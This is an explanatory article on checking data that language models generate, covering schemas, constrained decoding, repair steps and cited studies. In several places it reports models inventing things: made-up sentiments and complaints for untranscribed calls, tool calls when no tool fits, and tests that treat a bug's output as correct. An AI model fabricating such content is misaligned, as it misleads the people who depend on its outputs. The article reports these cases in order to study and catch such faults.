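# Detecting fabricated and spurious content in data generated by language models: what validation catches and what it misses

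## What can go wrong when a language model writes test or example data?

Synthetic data is data that a program makes up rather than collects. Software testers have used it for decades, mostly generating it with templates and random generators. Today the program is often a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. It can write five hundred customer complaints about late parcels in minutes, in varied wording and with names and dates. Real complaints take longer to gather and contain real people's details.

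Synthetic data from language models has four main uses. Testers run software on it to check that the software works correctly. Developers train other models on it, and *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes training sets of instructions with model answers, questions about a passage, and mathematical problems with worked solutions. Evaluators build benchmarks from it. Developers of agents (language models that act, for instance by calling tools or steering a simulator) use it to set up tasks, environments and simulated people. Hardly anyone reads all of the data in any of these cases, so errors that the checks miss are still there when the data is used. A model that trains on invented facts can learn them, as *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns, and a model that trains on broken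 code can get worse at writing code that runs.

Pipelines for generating data with a language model look much the same everywhere. Someone writes a specification of which fields a record has, which values are allowed, and what the data is for. A record is one generated item, such as a ticket or a question with its answer. A prompt turns the specification into instructions, and the generator, meaning the model together with its prompt and settings, writes records in bulk. A validator, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a record, then checks them. In the filtering step, the pipeline drops the rejected records or sends them back for repair, and keeps the rest as the dataset.

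*FormalRx* (2026), a project on translating mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check, started with 17,000 correct pairs of statement and translation. From these, the model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 70,000 variants, each with a deliberate error and a label naming the error. About 14,000 variants did not compile. A second language model checked the labels on the remaining 56,000, and 52,521 passed. Together, the two checks removed a quarter of the variants, and the compiler, the simplest check available, removed most of those. The counts don't show how many of the 52,521 have a wrong label that the second model missed.

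### Why a generator invents

A language model learns which texts are likely, so it learns what is true only to the extent that true statements are more likely than false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

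Their explanation is statistical. A model that has learned the form of sentences about birthdays will produce a date, but nothing in a person's name hints at the right one, and the other 364 are wrong. They prove that a model's error rate is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then after its first round of training a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later rounds of training can lower the error rate, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests push it up, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

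A language model can also write text that is likely but that the specification doesn't allow. For example, a specification may say that a shop sells eleven products. The model has learned from ordinary writing about shops, which makes thousands of other product names likely, so it may include products the shop doesn't sell.

### When invention is a fault

Synthetic data is meant to be made up, so the job can't be to find everything that is invented. A check that did so would flag all five hundred of those complaints, since no customer wrote them.

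"Not real" is a poor definition of a fault in synthetic data, as a study of health records shows. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam, 2025) counted a synthetic patient as hallucinated if no such patient existed in the population behind the data. The seven generators were statistical models and neural networks rather than language models, and the median hallucination rate was 99.1%. Yet prediction models trained on the data performed almost as well. The largest drop that El Emam detected was 0.0002 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The definition covers both impossible patients, such as a woman with prostate cancer, and unremarkable patients who happen not to exist. For most purposes, only the impossible ones are a problem. In *FormalRx*, the generator was instructed to write false translations, so a correct one would have been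 the defect.

A record has a fault, then, when it doesn't meet its specification. If the specification is vague, some questions about faults have no answer.

Consider a shop whose refund system accepts requests up to 30 days after purchase. To test it, the shop asks a generator for support tickets that refer to orders and products in its test database. One comes back like this:

```json
{
  "order_number": "A-10482",
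  "product": "Halden desk lamp",
  "purchase_date": "2026-03-02",
  "refund_date": "2026-03-20",
  "sentiment": "negative",
  "quote": "The switch broke after a week. I'd like my money back."
}
```

The refund date is the day the customer asks for the money. Suppose the order and the lamp are both in the database. The customer is fictional, which is fine.

Other tickets in the batch may be spurious, meaning that they should not be in the dataset, for several reasons. Hallucinated content presents something as real, or as backed by a source, when it is not, such as a ticket that names a "Halden desk lamp Pro" that the catalogue does not list. Extraneous content does not belong in the record, such as "Sure, here is your ticket" or a leftover "INSERT NAME". Out-of-specification content can be sensible but falls outside what the specification allows, such as a request to refund a gift card when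 the system handles only physical goods. This kind is easy to miss in software testing because a test on a forbidden input can still be consistent with itself, as *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out. Mislabelled content has the wrong tag or answer, such as "positive" on an angry complaint. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) says that language models "inevitably produce flawed samples with incorrect labels".

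These kinds of fault overlap, and a fault's kind doesn't determine how hard it is to catch. If the "Sure" comes before the record, the file won't load, but if it is inside the customer's quote, every field still has the right form and the ticket passes validation.

### Six requirements

Sorting faults by the requirement they break is more useful. The table lists these requirements roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

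| Requirement | A ticket that breaks it |
|---|---|
| 1. The record parses | "Sure, here is your ticket" stands before the opening brace |
| 2. Types and required fields are right | The refund date reads "three weeks later" |
| 3. Rules between fields hold | The refund date is 20 February, ten days before the purchase |
| 4. Named things exist | The product is a "Halden desk lamp Pro" |
| 5. The content is true or permitted by the specification | The sentiment is "positive", the quote a complaint about a broken switch |
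| 6. The record serves the purpose of the dataset | The dates lie 18 days apart, in a set meant to probe the 30-day limit |

The requirements are ordered by what a checker needs. Checking that a record parses takes only the record. Checking types and required fields also takes a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields and their allowed values. Constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking output while the model is writing, can prevent many faults at these two levels. Checking rules between fields requires someone to have thought of the rules, and checking that the things a record refers to exist requires a list from outside the record. The fifth requirement takes an understanding of what the words mean, and often of the world, and the sixth takes the whole dataset and a clear idea of what it is for. The order isn't strict, since looking up a product can be easier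 than writing a complicated rule about dates.

Zhang and colleagues separate the first two levels with two measures for JSON, the format of the ticket above. The first is the share of records that a program can parse. The second is the share that parse and also conform to the schema. If 97 of 100 tickets parse and 90 conform, a team that reports only the first measure leaves out seven tickets that parse but break the schema. For the third level, they define a violation rate, which is the number of failed checks divided by the total number of checks. This rate can be lower than the share of bad tickets. If a team runs five rules on each of 1,000 tickets and gets 50 failures, the violation rate is 1%, but as many as 5% of the tickets may be bad.

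A validator at the third level can also go wrong by rejecting tickets whose refund date is more than 30 days after purchase. The 30-day limit is a rule of the refund system, and the testers need tickets that break it to see whether the system turns them down.

The faulty ticket in the table's last row is the ticket printed above, unchanged. It meets the first five requirements, but a request on day 18 doesn't test what happens on day 30 or day 31 (1 and 2 April for this purchase). Five hundred tickets like it would not reveal a mistake at the boundary. Whether a record fails at this level can therefore depend on the other records in the dataset.

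*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) uses a similar scale for generated code, sorting faulty programs into those that break the language's syntax, those that fail when run, those that run but do the wrong thing, and those that work but are poor code.

### The oracle problem

A test of the refund system needs both a ticket and the decision the system ought to reach. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one is called the oracle problem. This problem is older than language models, and for many programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance.

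A language model can write a test oracle or act as one, and either way the verdict needs a basis. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and distinguish seven: a description of intended behaviour, the current code, an earlier version, a separate implementation, a person's criteria, basic signs of health such as not crashing, or what the model learned in training. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reaches a verdict without a specification. This is useful where no specification exists, but it leaves little to justify the verdict if someone disputes it.

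Suppose the refund code has a bug and accepts requests on day 31. A model that reads this code to write tests may well give "accept" as the expected result for day 31, so the test passes and the bug stays. Models are often shown the code. Among the approaches that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) counts, 60% include the code of the method under test in the prompt. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment on small benchmark functions in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the model wrote its tests from faulty code. The same paper points out that test generators are usually evaluated by whether their tests pass and how much of the code they exercise, and a test with a wrong expectation that matches the bug does well on both.

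### How good is a check?

Every check can miss spurious records and flag good ones, so one number can't describe how well it works. Recall is the share of spurious records that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are spurious. The false alarm rate is the share of good records that the check flags.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tickets are spurious, and a check flags 80 tickets, 60 of which are spurious. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 75%, and its false alarm rate is 20 in 900, or about 2%. If a better generator produces only 10 spurious tickets in 1,000, the same check, with the same recall and false alarm rate, flags about 6 spurious tickets and 22 good ones. Its precision falls to roughly 21% because spurious tickets are rarer.

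In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that builds training data for medical language models, a clinician read 60 synthetic items and flagged six for factual errors and four for hallucination. Two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, judged the same items. Each found three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations, a recall of 50% and 25%. These figures are rough, since finding one more hallucination would have doubled the second. They also depend on the clinician being right. Recall always has to be measured against some such stand-in for the truth, because nobody can count missed faults without another way of finding them.

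Zhang and colleagues collect roughly a hundred measures for six types of data: text, reasoning problems, tables, semi-structured records such as JSON and logs, images and video with text, and the tasks and action records of agents. They group the measures under four headings for quality (validity, fidelity to the target content or to real data, diversity, utility) and seven for trustworthiness (faithfulness to evidence, safety, robustness, fairness, privacy, provenance, and overlap with public benchmarks). The first three of the six requirements fall mostly under validity, the fifth under faithfulness and fidelity, and the sixth under diversity and utility. The fourth, that named things exist, has no heading of its own.

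Many of these measures describe a dataset as a whole, so they can't identify individual bad records. If you shuffle the refund dates among the tickets, every column keeps the same distribution, but some refunds are now dated before the purchase.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at what published projects measure. Of eight works on text, none reported a dedicated measure of validity, two covered it in part, and two measured faithfulness. The sample is small and was chosen to span the methods, and three of the eight works curate text from the web rather than generate it. The result is more meaningful when compared with other data types. Five of seven works on reasoning data measured validity, as did all six on agent data. In those fields a solver, a test suite or a simulator can run the check, but no comparable tool exists for deciding whether a customer's complaint makes sense.

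## Which faults do syntax, type and schema checks catch?

Syntax, type and schema checks compare a record's form with predefined rules. They are fast and give the same result for the same record every time, so pipelines usually run them first.

The first step is to parse the text. A JSON parser either builds a record or fails, and a single missing quotation mark can make it fail. A parse failure is therefore weak evidence about the content. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to fill in schemas from PDF documents. Of the 103 invalid results, 31 failed because of a comma before a closing brace, which JavaScript accepts but JSON does not.

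A schema validator comes next. The usual language for schemas is JSON Schema, and a schema for the refund ticket might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["order_number", "product", "purchase_date",
               "refund_date", "sentiment", "quote"],
  "properties": {
    "order_number":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$"},
    "product":       {"type": "string"},
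    "purchase_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "refund_date":   {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "sentiment":     {"enum": ["negative", "neutral", "positive"]},
    "quote":         {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The validator rejects a ticket that lacks one of the six required fields, has a seventh field, or has a sentiment other than the three allowed values, such as "furious". However, requiring a field can lead a generator to invent a value for it.

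JSON has no date type, so both dates are stored as text, and a type check would also accept "three weeks later". Only the schema's `"format": "date"` entry rules that out, and many validators ignore the entry unless the user switches format checks on. Some schemas instead use a pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, which rejects "three weeks later" but accepts 31 February.

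If the ticket also had a quantity, the schema could require a whole number from 1 to 20. This check would reject −3 but accept 12, even if the customer complained about a single lamp.

Standard JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing one field with another. Checking that the refund date is no earlier than the purchase date therefore takes a line of code, which works because dates in year-month-day order sort correctly as text:

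```python
ticket["refund_date"] >= ticket["purchase_date"]
```

Hand-written rules can also check content. One rule might reject any quote that contains "INSERT NAME", and another might flag tickets labelled "positive" that contain "my money back". The second rule catches the mislabelled complaint about the switch, but it also flags the ticket from the happy customer who got two lamps for her birthday and is returning one, and it misses every complaint that is worded differently.

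| Fault in the ticket | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| "Sure, here is your ticket" before the opening brace | Parsing |
| No sentiment field | Required fields |
| Refund date "three weeks later" | Date format |
| Sentiment "furious" | Enumerated values |
| Quantity −3 | Range |
| Refund date before purchase date | Hand-written rule |
| "Sure, here is your ticket" inside the quote | None, unless a rule bans the phrase |
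| Product "Halden desk lamp Pro" | None, unless the schema lists the catalogue |
| Sentiment "positive" on a complaint | None, except by crude keyword rules |
| Every refund in the set falls on day 18 | None, since each ticket is valid |

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary decoding picks one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the constrained version as a loop. In outline:

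1. An engine converts the schema into a grammar or a finite-state machine. A finite-state machine is a map of states, such as "inside the sentiment value", that records what may come next in each state and which state that leads to.
2. The engine finds the current state from the text so far and marks the tokens that may come next.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
4. The engine masks the other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero. It then renormalises the rest, dividing each by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
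5. The decoder picks a token, adds it to the text, and the loop repeats until the model produces its end marker.

Suppose the model has just written `"sentiment": "` in a ticket from an annoyed customer, and that only four tokens have any real probability.

| Next token | Model's probability | In the schema? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.50 | yes | 0.71 |
| frustrated | 0.30 | no | 0 |
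| neutral | 0.12 | yes | 0.17 |
| positive | 0.08 | yes | 0.11 |

The probabilities of the three permitted tokens add up to 0.70, so the engine divides each by 0.70. In general, a permitted token *t* with original probability *p*(*t*) gets the new probability *p*(*t*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens.

Masking out "frustrated" makes both the right label and the wrong one more likely, because renormalising divides its probability among the remaining tokens in proportion to what they already had, regardless of which is closest in meaning. If the model had given "frustrated" 90% and "negative" and "positive" 5% each, the last two would now have 50% each. Most of those tickets would have failed validation without the mask, but now half of them pass with the wrong label.

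The guarantee of a valid record holds only if the record is completed, and a length limit can still cut it off halfway. Engines also support only part of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues ran six of them on about 10,000 real schemas, and the best engine supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial engines supported the fewest schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted. Some engines accepted a schema and then failed to produce a record that met it. It is therefore worth running an ordinary validator afterwards.

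The slowdown depends on the engine. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured 5% to 27% on a recent version of a widely used serving program, but *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports waits 3.6 to 8.2 times as long for small models on school mathematics problems.

### How masking changes the mix of records

The engine checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid record, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. This can change which complete record is most likely.

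Suppose the schema allows two products, "Halden desk lamp" and "Norby shelf". The model starts the product name with "Halden" 60% of the time and with "Norby" 40% of the time. After "Halden" it strongly favours "floor lamp", which the shop doesn't sell, and gives "desk lamp" only 10%. After "Norby" it gives "shelf" 90%.

If the model writes freely and the pipeline discards invalid tickets, the model produces "Halden desk lamp" 6% of the time (60% × 10%) and "Norby shelf" 36% of the time (40% × 90%), so the valid tickets are 14% lamps and 86% shelves. With masking, the first word is still "Halden" 60% of the time, but "desk lamp" is then the only continuation allowed. The tickets become 60% lamps and 40% shelves, so masking reverses which record is more common.

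*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar allows only 00000 and every string that starts with 1. That makes 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17. Under masking it appears half the time, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the grammar allows only more 0s. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes two widely used open-source engines, XGrammar and Outlines, as masking and renormalising step by step, and proves that the output does not follow the model's own distribution over valid texts.

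The exact remedy is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will then finish a valid record. For the two products, this restores the ratio of 6 to 36. Computing that chance for a real schema is intractable, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from the state the engine already keeps. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, their best versions came on average four to five times closer to the right distribution than masking did, and they took at most 1.25 times as long. Generating records without masking and removing the invalid ones also gives the right mix and needs no new software, but in the example it discards 58% of the tickets.

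In synthetic data, overrepresentation is a fault of the dataset rather than of any single record. Every ticket about a Halden desk lamp is valid, but the dataset contains four times as many of them as the model would produce by default, and checks on individual tickets can't detect that.

### Valid form, wrong content

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured which faults disappear under constraints and which remain. Five small open models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) did 14 tasks, such as turning a receipt into JSON or writing function calls (structured requests that make a program do something). Each model did every task without constraints, then with each of two constraint engines, Outlines and XGrammar. Without constraints, each model produced 11 to 14 valid outputs. With either engine, all 14 were valid for every model.

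The constraint eliminated type errors. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini had scored zero because they wrote prices as text ("4.98" or "$4.98") where the schema required a number. With the constraint, they scored full marks because the amounts were already correct.

The schema check missed an omitted function call in a task that required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search call under all three conditions, and the record was valid because the schema required at least one call. Requiring at least two would have forced a second call, but couldn't have ensured that the call made sense. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar produced both calls with every parameter in place, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That record passed the schema and got full marks from Chavan's content score, which only checked whether the parameters were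 present.

With only fourteen hand-made tasks, a single task moves a model's validity by seven points, but a much larger test supports the same conclusion. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared their answers with a key that people had written with some help from a language model. It used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received all of these as text, so the "images" and "audio" scores do not measure how well they process images or sound.

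The main metric, value accuracy, is the share of fields in the answer key that the model's values match exactly. If the key lists the name Hal Ashby, the nationality American, and "false" for whether he is alive, a model that writes "United States" for the nationality and gets the other two right scores 67%, even though its record follows the schema. A record that breaks the schema scores zero.

| Source | Best model | Its records that pass the schema | Its value accuracy | Its records with every field right |
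|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Audio | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

On text, most models complied with the schema almost perfectly. More than 99.9% of GPT-5.4's records passed, but only about half had every field correct. Some of the gap comes from exact matching, which counts "First of December" as an error when the answer key has "December 1st", and marks a whole list wrong if its items are in a different order. Other mismatches are real errors that no schema could catch. In one meeting, the speakers gave a target market of "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35".

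These percentages come from an extraction task, where every field has a known answer in the source. They are not error rates for invented data, because an invented ticket has no answer key. The results apply best to pipelines that build records from documents, such as questions and answers about a passage. Singh and colleagues have a stake in the ranking because their company, JigsawStack, entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. The models they tested are now several releases old.

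They also had the providers of three models enforce the schema on the meeting records. The share of valid records rose by almost ten points for two Gemini models and fell by six for GPT-5.4. Value accuracy changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

Verma's experiment on tool calls isolates the effect of enforcing a schema most cleanly. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote every call in valid form, and about 55% of their calls were correct. Enforcing the schema changed that accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably because some calls had been right in substance but malformed. Verma also tested requests for which no available tool was suitable, and Mistral-7B still made a call more than half the time.

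### Do constraints make the content worse?

In the cases so far, the constraint fixed the form and mostly did not change the content. Several studies found that it makes the content worse, but they disagree about why.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes of lost accuracy: the prompt's request for a format such as JSON, which gives the model a second job besides solving the problem, and the mask that enforces the format. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Verma found the reverse on school mathematics problems, where asking for JSON helped two of three models, while the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

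The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because most of the disagreement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and in both the mask lowered its scores only slightly (by about two points in Lee and colleagues' averages). How much masking reduces scores seems to vary a great deal between models, so an average over six models is a poor predictor of its effect on another model.

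In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that masking shouldn't reduce accuracy. If the constraint permits the correct answer, masking divides the probability of each of its tokens by *Z*, which is at most 1, so the probability of the whole answer can't fall. They then tested open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and the required format fixed, and found that accuracy was at least as high with constraints as without them.

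The proof is sound, but it assumes that the constraint permits the answer in the form the model would write it. Engines often fix the order of the fields and sometimes the spacing. If the model would have put the fields in another order, or worked through the problem before answering, the mask prevents this and forces the model to write in a form where the right value may be less likely.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when the model was only prompted for JSON and when the engine enforced the schema, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 wrong entries with enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, which the schema accepted because it required only a whole number of at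 least 1. The argument of Nguyen and colleagues would rule out this drop if the prompts were identical and the engine permitted every valid layout. Something else must therefore have differed, perhaps the layout or the serving software, but Ray's experiment doesn't isolate it. A team that switches on the same feature may still get the same wrong durations.

Ray's main experiment tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on simple puzzles. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of records that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because without enforcement many of the correct answers were in malformed JSON. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate when the schema was enforced.

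When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their extraction from PDFs with the commercial providers' own schema enforcement, valid results fell from 107 to 77 out of 210, mainly because the providers refused some schemas outright. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had given 26 valid results with a plain prompt. Where the providers accepted the schema, enforcement made the content more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% of fields correct on credit agreements. On research papers, GPT-5 rose from 0% to 32.3% and GPT-5.2 from 6.2% to 51.0%. Without enforcement, both models had mostly failed to return valid JSON for those papers. A schema for financial reports with 369 fields produced no valid results with or without enforcement.

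Constraints raise accuracy most clearly when a model can do the task but gets the format wrong. In a test with 100 instructions, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing JSON grammar improved the results and enforcing the full schema improved them further. Diffusion language models, which fill in text in no fixed order, gain a lot from constraints. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), one such model's score on function calls fell from 63.9% to 22.3% when it sampled at random instead of taking the most likely token, and constraints prevented most of that fall.

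Schema constraints also help when they contain information about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names. A constraint that allowed exactly four letters ruled out some wrong answers that a plain text field would have accepted, and on tasks of this kind such constraints raised scores by up to 17.4 points. For the refund ticket, this is a reason to list the three sentiments and the eleven products in the schema rather than leave those fields open, provided the lists are complete.

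A grammar helps less when a model already writes good JSON. On *STAGE* (2026), a test of turning text into JSON, a grammar raised the schema validity of Qwen3-4B by three points and lowered its value accuracy by two. Newer commercial models seem to lose little from structured output. Lee and colleagues found no loss from asking for a format in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano. But when they enforced an XML grammar on GPT-5.4 nano, its math accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

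The best-supported way to avoid the loss is to let the model work in free text and convert the result afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them for two. It doubles the number of model calls, which matters for a large dataset.

Even when enforcing a schema doesn't reduce accuracy, it stops the schema check from detecting wrong answers. In Ray's main experiment, 80.3% of the answers were wrong without enforcement. The schema check rejected wrong answers amounting to 30.8% of the total, which works out to a recall of 38%. It also rejected 39% of the right answers because they were malformed. With enforcement, 89% of the answers were wrong and essentially all of them passed, so recall fell to about zero. Running the same schema again after constrained decoding can reveal a cut-off record or a fault in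 the engine, but evidence about the content has to come from checks the engine did not enforce, such as the comparison of the two dates.

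## Can a strict format or a repair step cause fabrication?

A schema can require an answer that the source does not contain. Suppose the shop uses a model to turn recorded phone calls into refund tickets, and nobody transcribed one of the calls. The schema still requires the sentiment to be "negative", "neutral" or "positive", so any ticket for that call that passes the schema check has an invented sentiment. This would be harmless in a ticket about a fictional customer, but this ticket is supposed to describe a real call.

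Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the format contributes to such inventions. Forty social-media posts came with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply. Twenty support tickets came with details such as priority and call length, but had "call audio not transcribed" where the customer's words should have been. Any concrete claim about what these people said or felt was therefore fabricated, and a short program could score the JSON answers. A language model judged the prose answers. Thirteen models answered the same question about each input in three formats:

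- Prose, in two to four sentences.
- JSON with an escape value, meaning that every field also accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- JSON with required fields and no escape value. For the posts, these included a sentiment from a fixed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a typical reaction.

The table shows how often answers about the posts contained fabrications. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except Claude Opus 4.8's figures for the JSON formats, which come from 53 trials each.

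| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's fabrication depended almost entirely on the format. Given the same posts and question, the model fabricated in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 answers with required fields.

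The results from the other models give less support to Usman's claim that "the form itself causes hallucination". Seven of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in at least 88% of their prose answers, so required fields could not raise their rates much. Sonnet fabricated at about the same rate in every format. Haiku fabricated less with required fields than in prose, because it refused the format all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields. Opus refused in 39 of its 53 trials.

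Telling models not to infer sentiment did not reliably reduce fabrication. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. It did stop Phi-4 from fabricating, and that model returned null in every field.

### Fields with no room for a caveat

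In the support tickets, how often GPT-5.5 fabricated content depended on the field. When fields were required, it invented a sentiment for all 20 untranscribed calls. It labelled customers "frustrated", apparently because the ticket listed a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three of the 20 tickets. It never invented a customer quote, and wrote "no quote available" instead.

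Usman's explanation is that a model can write a caveat in free text but not in a field with a fixed set of values or a list with a minimum length. This fits the sentiment field well. It fits the list less well, since a list of strings can contain "no complaints available" as its one item, and GPT-5.5 mostly avoided inventing complaints. Even an honest caveat can cause an error, because a program that expects a quote will treat "No quote available" as the customer's words.

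None of the three Claude models fabricated on the tickets, although Sonnet had done so for 90% of the posts. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program can read. When the transcript was included, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence.

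*PhantomFill* has one author and covers two kinds of constructed input, both in English. Usman ran the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Sonnet's results differed between posts and tickets, which is a good reason not to apply any of these rates to other kinds of data.

### When an escape value helps

Usman's remedy is to give every required field with a fixed set of values an escape value. In the ticket schema this is a one-line change:

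```json
"sentiment": {"enum": ["negative", "neutral", "positive",
                       "insufficient_evidence"]}
```

The change cut GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100% to 0% but failed for most of the other models. Eight of the nine open-weight models still fabricated in at least 92% of answers, and the ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60%.

Usman then ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding that always permitted the escape value. In about 200 trials, none used it for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction. Two models used it a dozen times in total for a less important field, the level of controversy, so those two models were able to produce it.

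A second experiment suggests that enforcement itself can make small models use an escape value less. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) asked three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". The models answered in English and Korean, and no tool was suitable for 200 of the requests. On those requests, a grammar that allowed only the tool names and "None" lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with free generation. On requests that did have a suitable tool, the grammar raised accuracy in all six.

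Even so, the Qwen3 models correctly answered "None" to 36% to 64% of the unsuitable requests under the grammar, while Usman's five models almost never used their escape value. One difference is that the Qwen3 models' prompts for these requests included two worked examples with "None" as the answer. Such examples may help models use the escape value, but neither experiment tested this.

A generator may also use an escape value when the source does contain the answer. In their extraction benchmark, Ferguson and colleagues separately count hallucinations, where the model gives a value but the source has none, and omissions, where the model leaves out a value that the source has. A team that adds an escape value needs to test it on records with and without the answer to see whether it has only exchanged one error for the other.

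### What repair can restore

Repairing a rejected record can restore information only if that information still exists somewhere, such as in the raw text, the specification, the source or the error message. Otherwise, the repair has to invent or delete something.

| Repair | What it can restore | What it can only invent or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing syntax | A complete record with a stray comma | The missing end of a truncated record |
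| Converting types | A date written as "20 March 2026" | The day in "early March" |
| Filling in defaults | A value that the specification fixes for every record | A value that varies between records |
| Returning the error to the generator | Whatever the message or the source makes clear | Everything else |
| Regenerating | Nothing from the rejected record | The whole record |

Syntax repair is safest when the text is complete. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (2026) describes simple rules for repairing generated Python tests. One rule restores a test by adding a forgotten import line. Another removes tests that the length limit cut short, so whatever they would have checked is lost. Closing a truncated record can be worse than removing it. The quote is the last field in the refund ticket, so if the text stops at "I'd like my", adding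 a quotation mark and a brace produces a ticket that passes the schema with an unfinished quote.

Type conversion can hide a guess. A purchase date of "02/03/2026" means 2 March in Britain and 3 February in the United States. Both dates are valid and fall before the refund on 20 March, so later checks on the ticket won't reveal a wrong choice.

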